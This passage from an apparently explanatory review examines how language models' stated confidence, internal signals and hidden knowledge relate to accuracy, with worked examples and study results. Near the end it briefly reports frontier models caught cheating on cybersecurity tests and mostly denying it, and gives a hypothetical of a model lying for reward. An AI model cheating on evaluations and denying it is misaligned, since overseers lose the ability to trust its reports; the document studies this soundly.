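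On mathematics questions, unstable rankings tended to go with wrong answers, and combining the rankings with agreement often identified unreliable answers better than agreement alone. On HotpotQA, a test of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked all five replies almost equally whether they were right or wrong. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that replies about facts often differ only in style, which gives the model little basis for ranking them. Adding the rankings to agreement lowered scores on a measure of how well uncertainty separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. Claude's score fell from 0.839 to 0.742, and DeepSeek R1's fell by nearly 0.05.

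## Right answers a model knows but does not give

In the running example, the model answered 30 of the 100 questions wrongly and declined 20. It may have learned the answers to some of these 50 questions without giving them. How many depends on what counts as knowing a fact, and researchers use at least four definitions.

| The model knows a fact if | Found among the 50 | Known facts out of 100 |
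|---|---|---|
| it gives the right answer when asked once | 0 | 50 |
| it gives the right answer at least once in ten more samples | 12 | 62 |
| it picks the right answer from four options | 25, or about 17 after correcting for guessing | 67 |
| a classifier that reads its internal activity ranks the right answer above the wrong ones | 25 | 75 |

The model therefore knows 12, 17 or 25 facts that it does not give as answers, depending on the test. The table counts the 50 answers the model got right as known under every test, although some may have been lucky guesses.

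The model's confidence gap on its 80 answers is 16.25 points. Comparing its mean confidence of 78.75% with the 75 known facts would wrongly suggest almost no overconfidence, because the model stated its confidence in the answers it gave, not in answers that another test drew out.

### Asking again, with and without reasoning

Repeated sampling can find many more right answers than a single attempt. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average when they chose the most probable token at each step. For 44.3% of the questions, at least one of 1,000 random samples was right.

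Some of that increase is luck. If each sample has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that picks at random from 20 plausible record labels has a 40% chance of naming the right one at least once in 10 samples, and a 99% chance in 100 samples. Guessing like this on all 50 questions in the running example would recover about 20 answers, more than the 12 in the table. A right answer among the samples also doesn't help much if the model can't tell which one it is. Choosing the most common of the 1,000 answers was only 22.0% accurate.

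Reasoning can help a model give correct answers that it rarely reaches through sampling alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, and drew up to 100 samples per question. Every model found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled in some comparisons. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, so they required little step-by-step work.

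To find out why reasoning helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy on a single answer from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set of factual questions. Extra computation therefore helps even when the text is meaningless. The content of the reasoning also helps. With reasoning turned off, giving the model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning, without any that gave away the answer, recovered most of the benefit. However, reasoning that contained a false fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

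The result of asking a model a question once therefore depends on how the researcher asks it, and even the prompt can make a small difference. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on another dataset.

### Picking the answer from a list

Multiple choice lets a model guess, and it also lets a model recognise an answer that it could not produce. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. If it knows k of n answers and each question has m options, the expected number of right answers is

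x = k + (n − k) / m,

which rearranges to

k = (mx − n) / (m − 1).

With 25 right answers to 50 four-option questions, k is 50 / 3, or about 17. The other 8 right answers are lucky guesses.

This correction often overestimates how many answers a model knows, because the model may be able to rule out some options without knowing the answer. If it could always rule out one wrong option, a third of its guesses would be right, and a score of 25 would mean it knew 12 or 13 answers. If it could always rule out two, it would get 25 right on average without knowing any.

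The same arithmetic applies to a result in *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025), which tested nine models on three sets of factual questions, with and without a list of options that included wrong answers. The largest relative gain in accuracy from adding the options was 460%, when GPT-4o mini rose from 8.46% to 47.43% on SimpleQA.

With four options, a model that could answer 8.46% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score 8.46 + 91.54 / 4, or 31.3%. Guessing alone would therefore raise the score by 270%, which is about 23 of the 39 points gained. The other 16 must come from the right answer being easier to recognize. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice score is 29.9%, about 3.5 times its original score instead of 5.6 times.

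Even those 16 points need not come from facts the model had learned. If GPT-4o mini kept its original right answers, it chose correctly on about 43% of the remaining questions. Guessing after ruling out one wrong option would be right a third of the time, and after ruling out two, half the time. The model could therefore have reached 43% by ruling out one option on some questions and two on others.

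A relative improvement also looks largest when the starting score is low. A model that knew 1% of the answers could reach nearly 26% by guessing the rest, an improvement of almost 2,500%. Chhikara also reports that the options cut calibration error by up to 90%, but higher accuracy alone lowers that error in an overconfident model.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact or because it cannot recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these cases for 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage that leads up to the fact in the article, typically about 100 words. They counted the fact as stored if the model could then either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact.

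A fact counted as known only if the model passed a harder test, which was to answer four questions about it correctly without the passage. Two questions followed the order of the article, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers sampled eight replies for each task or question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be right.

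Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Smaller models more often had not stored a fact at all. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of missing facts fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that a model had stored but could not recall reached 33% even with reasoning.

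Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. Questions that reversed the article's order were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts on these questions and 82.9% on questions that followed the order. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models seem to have learned the connection in both directions.

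Part of the gap between stored and recalled facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as stored but only 66% as recalled. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller. The requirement to answer reversed questions does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its stored facts even when only questions in the article's order were counted.

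The effect of reasoning is better evidence that recall is a separate problem from storage. Reasoning helped models trained to reason give 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly helped models work out or guess answers. However, all the facts came from Wikipedia, and models may have stored far fewer facts from less prominent sources.

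### Ranking answers by a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity is the set of numbers it computes on the way to its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, they take every pair of a right and a wrong answer, score both, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

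The scores can come from the model's output, such as token probability or P(True), or from its internal activity. If an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every output score, the researchers call the difference hidden knowledge.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Token probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. P(True) ranked five correctly, and a score from internal activity ranked all eight. K can be perfect without much confidence in the right answers, as the internal score was 46.5% for "Volvo Buses" and 8.0% for "Volvo", compared with 6.5% for the wrong answer "BMW Group".

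The internal score came from a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in one layer of the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The researchers set the weights using 2,000 training questions, which covered the same topics as the test (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors) but different facts.

The classifier had a higher K than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and topic, and P(True) was always the best output score. On average, the classifier's K was 40% higher than P(True)'s in relative terms. The gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. A 40% gap could mean, for example, that the classifier ranked 70% of pairs correctly and P(True) ranked 50% correctly, not that the models knew 40% more facts.

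For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. When the researchers added the right answer, the classifier ranked it first on about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. That 9% fell to 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

The classifier helped less than these figures suggest. Choosing the sample with the highest classifier score gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for asking once. Adding the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%. That is still a net gain on only about one in seven of the questions the models had failed, whereas the classifier in the running example finds the answer to half of them.

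### What a classifier learns from its training labels

In these results, a classifier finds the right answer in the model's activity. This shows that the model knows the answer only if the classifier uses what the model has learned about the fact. The classifier could instead rely on the wording of the answers or the difficulty of the questions.

A classifier learns whatever separates the answers labelled right from those labelled wrong. If a researcher labels a model's ordinary answers, most of the right ones will come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The classifier may then learn to recognise familiar questions, which does not help it choose between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training mostly on questions whose answers the model probably knew. They paired the model's right answer to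 each question with a wrong answer sampled from it at high temperature.

The classifier could also have learned another shortcut, a preference for tidy names, because the right answers in the training set matched names in a database while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The right answers that the researchers added to the test came from the same database, so this preference might explain part of the 9%. A preference for probable answers could not explain it, because the model gave those added answers very low probabilities. Training a classifier on only the text of each answer would show how much the form of the name matters.

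Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran a similar control with logic problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter model was given premises and a conclusion and had to judge whether the conclusion followed. A classifier that read the model's activity separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. When the researchers removed the premises, which made it impossible to judge the logic, the AUROC was still 0.82. The wording of the conclusions therefore explained much of the result, but not all of it. When an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one in different roles, the AUROC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them.

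Bad labels can add to the problem. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, grading by shared keywords produced misleading evidence of internal knowledge, because the grades depended partly on the wording of the text. With more careful grading, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness in a 4-billion-parameter model better than its internal activity did (0.947 against 0.818). The models often failed by writing incomplete conclusions. Short factual answers offer fewer visible clues to correctness, so the effect is probably weaker for them.

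*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to balance the labels so that the text of an answer gives no information about its label. Another is to use a signal that needs no labels, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave a small Classical Chinese model descriptions of 92 real and 92 invented historical events. Its perplexity was 2.4 times as high for the invented events.

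Question difficulty can also mislead a classifier. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On factual questions, for two of the three models, a classifier using another model's activity did about as well as one using the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, so one model's activity could indicate which questions were hard for the other. On questions that only one model answered correctly, the classifier using the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5%.

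Some of the information is therefore specific to the model, but much of it is not. This objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*, because K compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't distinguish them.

### Whether a classifier works on new topics

A researcher may have no labelled answers to questions similar to a hard-to-verify one, so a classifier would have to learn from questions that are easy to verify and then work on hard ones. *Inside-Out* did not test this, since its training and test questions covered the same four topics. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* describes transfer between sets of questions as a continuing difficulty.

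Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference in a model's activity between right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their activity lay along the resulting direction. A direction found with school science questions worked on related subjects in MMLU but not on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In two of three small models, the directions for school science, biology and misconceptions were almost at right angles to one another, so a score along one was little use for the other subjects.

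The paper first reported that these directions picked the right answer far more often than token probability did. Its October 2026 version is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the early gains are poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

Misconceptions may be especially difficult to detect. According to Ashuach and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model recalls a false association, its activity looks the same as when it recalls a true one. A classifier could then detect that the model had recalled an association, but not whether it was true.

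### Information the model does not use

If a classifier avoids all these problems and reliably ranks right answers first, then by the definition in *Inside-Out*, the model knows those answers. In ordinary speech, however, someone who knows a fact can use it. A model's activity could contain information about the right answer that never affects what the model writes, just as a laboratory can find clear evidence of a disease in the blood of a patient who does not know about it.

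The small model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, although half were invalid. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, not far below the classifier's 0.96. The model gave the wrong answers because it always scored "yes" higher than "no", even when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It is reasonable to credit this model with some knowledge, since a better prompt was enough to make it answer much more accurately.

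That knowledge was also barely hidden, because anyone with access to the output scores could find it. In a related model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage was smaller, at 0.989 against 0.980. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence is convincing for these logic problems but not conclusive for facts, because the P(True) score in *Inside-Out* also compared a model's scores for two possible verdicts. The classifier still ranked answers better than P(True) did.

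The right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples are the hardest to call knowledge in the ordinary sense. Reasoning might help the model give some of them, but *Thinking to Recall* used similar questions with different models, so it can't show whether those particular answers would appear. A more direct test would be to alter the activity that the classifier reads and see whether the model's answer changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence. Until someone shows such an effect, the model may be unable to use some of the 75 known facts in the running example.

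Multiple choice and ranking added answers also require someone to supply the right answer, which nobody can do for an unsettled question. A researcher can still sample many answers and score them with a classifier, but the right one may not be among them. Low scores for every sample are evidence of doubt, but they do not show that the model knows the answer.

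## Doubt a model has but does not state

A model that gives different answers each time it is asked the same question has some doubt about the answer, whatever percentage it writes beside it. Suppose a researcher puts each of the 80 attempted questions in the running example to the model ten more times, and on average 66% of the new replies match the original answer. If this agreement counts as the model's internal confidence, the confidence gap splits into two parts:

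stated confidence − accuracy = (stated confidence − internal confidence) + (internal confidence − accuracy)

The model's mean stated confidence was 78.75% and its accuracy was 62.5%, a gap of 16.25 points. Of these, 12.75 points are unexpressed doubt, because the model stated higher confidence than its consistency of 66% supports. The other 3.5 points are misjudgement, because the model repeated its answers slightly more often than they were right. Better reporting could remove the unexpressed doubt but not the misjudgement.

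A researcher can measure unexpressed doubt without an answer key, since both numbers come from the model. This makes it useful for unsettled questions.

### How the split depends on the internal signal

Agreement is one measure of internal confidence, and another can give a very different split. The results of Wang, Ni and colleagues for Llama 3.1 70B are an example. On questions with one right answer, the model's stated confidence averaged 94.8% and its accuracy was 48.0%, a gap of 46.8 points.

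| Internal signal | Mean | Unexpressed doubt | Misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 51.3% | 43.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 77.6% | 17.2 points | 29.6 points |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 15.6 points | 31.2 points |

When doubt is measured by how often the model's answers agree, nearly all of the gap seems to be doubt the model had but did not state. When it is measured by P(True), most of the gap is misjudgement. Agreement overestimates unstated doubt on questions with six right answers, giving 56.4 points in a total gap of only 30.6, because a model that alternates between right answers looks doubtful.

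If a classifier trained on graded answers is calibrated, its average score equals the model's accuracy. The misjudgement is then zero, and the whole gap, 16.25 points in the running example, counts as unexpressed doubt. This result follows from how the researcher built the classifier and would be the same if the model had no doubts of its own.

Asking a model to express doubt can also change its internal confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The calibration error of internal confidence, taken from the answer-letter probabilities, averaged 0.11 with an ordinary prompt and 0.28 when the prompt asked for a hedged answer and gave five examples. Stated and internal confidence should therefore be measured on the same replies.

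### Steering stated confidence towards an internal estimate

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for one direction in a model's internal activity that predicts its accuracy and another that predicts its stated confidence. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on questions from TriviaQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA and MATH.

To find the accuracy direction, researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and used its activity before it began to reply to predict the share of right answers. For stated confidence, they predicted the percentage the model gave when asked to rate its chances of being right without answering. In Qwen2.5, the predictions explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine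 similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when it writes a percentage. The angle between the two directions is weak evidence for this on its own, because almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular when the activity has thousands of dimensions. The result also depends on how the directions are found. The similarity reached 0.26 when they computed each direction by subtracting the average activity for low values from the average activity for high values.

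It fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution. The researchers suggest that reasoning disrupts the model's confidence. But the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they measured the activity before the model wrote anything, so the instructions must have caused the change.

A separate experiment tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. The researchers used 11 prompts to make the model state high or low confidence in the same question, and averaged the resulting differences in its activity. They then steered the model by adding this average difference to its activity as it wrote. Mistral's mean stated confidence on MATH was 64.7% without steering, and steering could lower it to 23.1% or raise it to 99.0%. Qwen2.5 responded less on TruthfulQA, where the same range of steering moved its confidence only from 52.6% to 64.1%.

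Finally, they estimated the model's accuracy on each MATH question from its activity and steered the percentage confidence it stated towards that estimate. Calibration error fell in all three models.

| Model | Calibration error without steering | Calibration error with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, but the steered model benefited from graded answers, which the researchers used to fit and calibrate the accuracy estimate. Graded answers can fix calibration without access to a model's internals, as in the running example, where relabelling the two confidence levels was enough. A fairer test would compare steering against relabelling on both AUROC and calibration.

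Like any confidence given before answering, the estimate is the same for right and wrong answers to a given question. Miao and Ungar tested the full procedure only on MATH, where grading is easy. On hard-to-verify questions, the procedure would lack graded answers, as other classifiers do.

### Training agreement into stated confidence

A developer could train a model to state a better percentage instead of steering it each time it answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, after preregistering the method and stopping conditions. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. Other signals from the same model had much higher AUROCs: 0.701 for a measure based on its first-token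 probabilities and up to 0.837 for a classifier reading its activity.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of another 2,000 questions and set a target for the model's stated confidence, from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli planned to train it only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. All ten samples were right for 87% of these questions, so almost all the training targets were high. After training, the model's AUROC was 0.509 and its accuracy had fallen from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, the study was to stop at that point.

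Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the model had learned more from the targets than how to write a percentage. Almost every confidence it stated was either 5% or 95%. Its 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and its 95% answers 77.1% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, so the confidence gap nearly vanished even though both groups were off by more than 17 points. Accuracy was about 7.5 points lower than before training, the same drop as with the filtered questions, so false answers in the training set probably don't explain it.

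The revised experiment is exploratory, because Cacioli chose the change after seeing why the original plan had failed, and the result needs repeating on other models. It also shows less about unexpressed doubt than the paper's title suggests. The confidence targets were based on how many of the model's sampled answers were correct, not how many agreed with one another. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would have perfect agreement but a target of 5%. Using correctness explains why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, far higher than agreement achieves in other studies. The training taught the model to predict how its answers would be graded, and it required an answer key. Training on agreement would need no key, but it would teach the model to state high confidence in a misconception it always repeats.

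### Scoring hedges such as "probably"

Most chatbot users see a model's doubt expressed in hedges, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain", and never as a percentage. Yona and colleagues argue that by hedging, a model can still give answers it would otherwise withhold, while marking them as doubtful. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and well-calibrated confidence (AUROC 0.71) had to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut errors to 5% by abstaining.

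For this to work, the wording has to match the model's internal confidence. Researchers test the match by splitting a reply into separate claims. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", in which "possibly" applies only to the date. Each claim receives a decisiveness score, which is the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. A language model usually estimates this. The researchers also sample more replies and take the share that do not contradict the claim as the model's internal confidence. The faithfulness of the reply is then

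1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Suppose the first claim has a decisiveness and an internal confidence of 100%. The date has a decisiveness of 50%, but 90% of the other replies are consistent with it, so the model hedged the date more than it needed to. The differences are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the faithfulness is 0.8.

A model that never hedges scores well on questions it always answers the same way, so researchers often average faithfulness evenly over all levels of internal confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, as does *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

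That is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that attached "it's fifty-fifty" to every claim would be off by 25 points on average and score 0.75. It would score higher than the leading models without helping readers choose which claims to believe. A faithfulness score should therefore come with a measure of whether decisiveness tracks internal confidence.

### What readers infer from wording and length

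Even a well-chosen hedge helps only if readers understand it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on MMLU and from GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of the models' internal confidence, measured by answer-letter probability or P(True).

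People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. In another experiment, the researchers varied how certain each explanation sounded and how long it was. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people overestimate accuracy less and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

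The way people read the answers can therefore add a third part to the confidence gap. If readers of the 80 answers in the running example had an average confidence of 85% in them, they would be 22.5 points too confident. Of these, 6.25 points would come from how they read the answers, 12.75 from doubt the model did not state and 3.5 from the model's misjudgement.

The effect of an answer's length on readers' confidence may depend on how much text is added. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), answers tailored to the reader were 21 words longer, and length did not predict how much readers' confidence changed. An extra sentence of background adds much less text than replacing a brief explanation with a long one.

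*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging with 210 people, who read messages from an AI system that had placed only 36% of the pieces in a puzzle correctly. The last column gives the difference between people's average ratings of right and wrong placements.

| Type of message | How confident the system seemed | How likely people thought it was right | Right minus wrong |
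|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| With a description | 85.7 | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Hedged by the model itself | 56.6 | 61.5 | 8.8 |

The model's own hedges made it seem as unsure as the other hedged messages did, but they were much less useful for spotting mistakes. Hedging on the answers that are likely to be wrong is harder than sounding less sure in general. Even with the most useful hedges, people overestimated the system's accuracy by 20 points.

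Abstention doesn't seem to change how people read the answers a system does give. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people did not perceive more confidence in the answers of a system that sometimes refused, although refusals could suggest that the system answers only when sure.

Hedges also mean different things to different people. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 hedged answers might express. In English, the average range was 38.7% to 61.3%, so a hedge covered about 23 points on average, more than the confidence gap in the running example. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain phrases than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. The true disagreement may be greater, because the researchers excluded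 annotators whose ratings were too far from the intended level of certainty.

Terranova and colleagues used these ratings to convert models' hedges into probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages but worse calibrated than agreement or token probability. Without answer options, hedges did better than token probability, with a calibration error of 0.490 compared with 0.537. Both errors are too large for either signal to be reliable.

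### Full Fact's test of chatbots

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports on questions closer to those people ask in daily life. The British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and acknowledged its limits.

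Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current. Several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and there were a few clear inconsistencies.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day is a form of repeated sampling, so it can reveal doubt that no single reply expresses. If the chatbot gives one answer on Sunday and a different one on Monday, both without a caveat, at least one of them sounded too certain. However, the answer might have changed because the developer updated the model overnight or because the model found a different web page, rather than because the model was in doubt. Asking the question ten times within an hour would make these other explanations less likely.

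Full Fact's test can't be used to calculate a confidence gap, because its transparency marks are not probabilities. It also has only 22 questions, and ten weeks of replies don't make up for that. If a chatbot answered 20 of them correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions would run from about 72% to 97%, however often Full Fact repeated the same questions.

An earlier trial by Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, mostly about false claims and fake images circulating online. The trial counted failures on claims that the charity was already checking, so it gives no error rate. OpenAI reasonably objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full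 Fact had contacted it, and by then the chatbot may have had published fact-checks to draw on. Full Fact had already seen some models correct themselves using such fact-checks.

### Errors, miscalibration, unexpressed doubt and lies

A confident false answer can look the same to a reader whether the model was mistaken, hid its doubt or lied. The invented examples below are all about who directed *Rashomon* (Akira Kurosawa).

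| Case | Example | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model answers "Mizoguchi" with 60% confidence. Six in ten samples agree, and 60% of such answers are right. | Compare the answer with a key. |
| Miscalibration | The model answers "Mizoguchi" with 90% confidence. Nine in ten samples agree, but only 70% of such answers are right. | Compare confidence with accuracy over many answers. |
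| Unexpressed doubt | The model answers "Mizoguchi" with 90% confidence, but only five in ten samples agree. | Compare stated confidence with agreement or another internal signal. |
| Lying | The model represents Kurosawa as the director but answers "Mizoguchi" because it expects a reward for that answer. | Compare its answers with and without the reward, and test what its internal activity represents as true. |

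A lie is an assertion of something the model represents as false, so an answer key can't detect one. A model that represented Mizoguchi as the director and answered "Kurosawa" to mislead someone would be lying, even though the answer would be marked correct. Agreement between repeated answers can't detect a lie either, since a model with a steady reason to lie will give the same answer every time. A classifier that ranks another answer higher is some evidence of a lie, but it may be using information that the model itself does not use. The evidence is stronger if the model also gives the other answer whenever it has no reason to lie.

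It is less clear whether unexpressed doubt is dishonest. Yona and colleagues treat faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty, and a model that writes "90%" when half its samples disagree misleads the reader. But it has lied about its confidence only if it internally represents that confidence as lower than 90%. A simpler explanation is that the model produces the percentage without using the accuracy estimate, which fits the weak relation that Miao and Ungar found between that estimate and stated confidence.

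Yona and colleagues also cite research in which developers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The training did not carry over to false factual answers, which is what one would expect if the models had not represented those answers as false.

Lies are easier to identify when the question is about the model's own actions. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught five leading models cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A researcher can use a log to prove that such a denial is false. To show that it is a lie, the researcher would also need evidence that the model still had a record of its actions, for instance that the log was in its context when it replied.

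## Reporting accuracy, structure and confidence together

Separate averages for accuracy, support and confidence hide how the three combine. Of the 80 answers in the running example, 50 are right, 41 have sound support and 50 are stated with 90% confidence, but these totals don't show whether the confident answers are also the well-supported ones. A researcher has to count the answers with each combination of the three properties.

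| | Right, sound support | Right, unsound support | Wrong, sound support | Wrong, unsound support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 30 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 60% confidence | 5 | 7 | 4 | 14 |

### What the eight counts mean for users and developers

Someone who asks a hard-to-verify question can see the model's confidence and perhaps check its support, but usually can't confirm the answer. In the table, answers with sound support are right more often at both confidence levels. At 90% confidence, 30 of the 32 answers with sound support are right (94%), compared with 8 of the 18 without it (44%). At 60% confidence, 5 of the 9 answers with sound support are right (56%), compared with 7 of the 21 without it (33%). Supported answers at 60% are right slightly more often than unsupported ones at 90%, although these groups are small enough for chance to explain the difference.

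A user can accept the 30 confident, correct and well-supported answers and explain them to someone else. The 5 correct, well-supported answers at 60% confidence are just as good, but a user who goes by the percentage may discard them or spend time checking them. To a developer, they may be a sign that the model's confidence doesn't fully reflect the strength of its evidence.

An ordinary accuracy score counts the 15 right answers with unsound support as successes. These answers do no harm to a user who needs only the answer, but anyone who repeats the explanation passes on a mistake. The 8 given with 90% confidence should worry a developer more than the 7 given with 60%, because the same faulty step could produce confident wrong answers to related questions.

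A user cannot detect the 6 wrong answers with sound support by reading the explanation, and would need an independent source. A developer would gain little by correcting the model's reasoning, since the evidence was true but happened to point to a wrong answer. In 4 of these cases the model gave only 60% confidence, which is reasonable when the evidence is inconclusive.

The 10 confident wrong answers with unsound support are the most dangerous for a user who trusts the percentages, so a developer should probably start with them. The 14 at 60% confidence come with some warning. A developer could make the model decline every question where its confidence is 60%, but this would remove 12 right answers along with 18 wrong ones.

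### Four confidence gaps from the same answers

The size of the confidence gap depends on what the researcher counts as confidence and as success.

| Measurement choice | Mean confidence | Success rate | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, answers as graded | 78.75% | 62.5% | 16.25 points |
| Stated confidence, corrected for the grader's errors | 78.75% | 59.4% | 19.4 points |
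| Stated confidence, answer must be right and supported | 78.75% | 43.75% | 35 points |
| Agreement among samples, answers as graded | 66% | 62.5% | 3.5 points |

The 16.25-point gap is the right figure for comparison with other results from the same key and grader. The 19.4-point gap is more useful for deciding how far to discount the model's percentages, because it corrects for the grader's mistakes.

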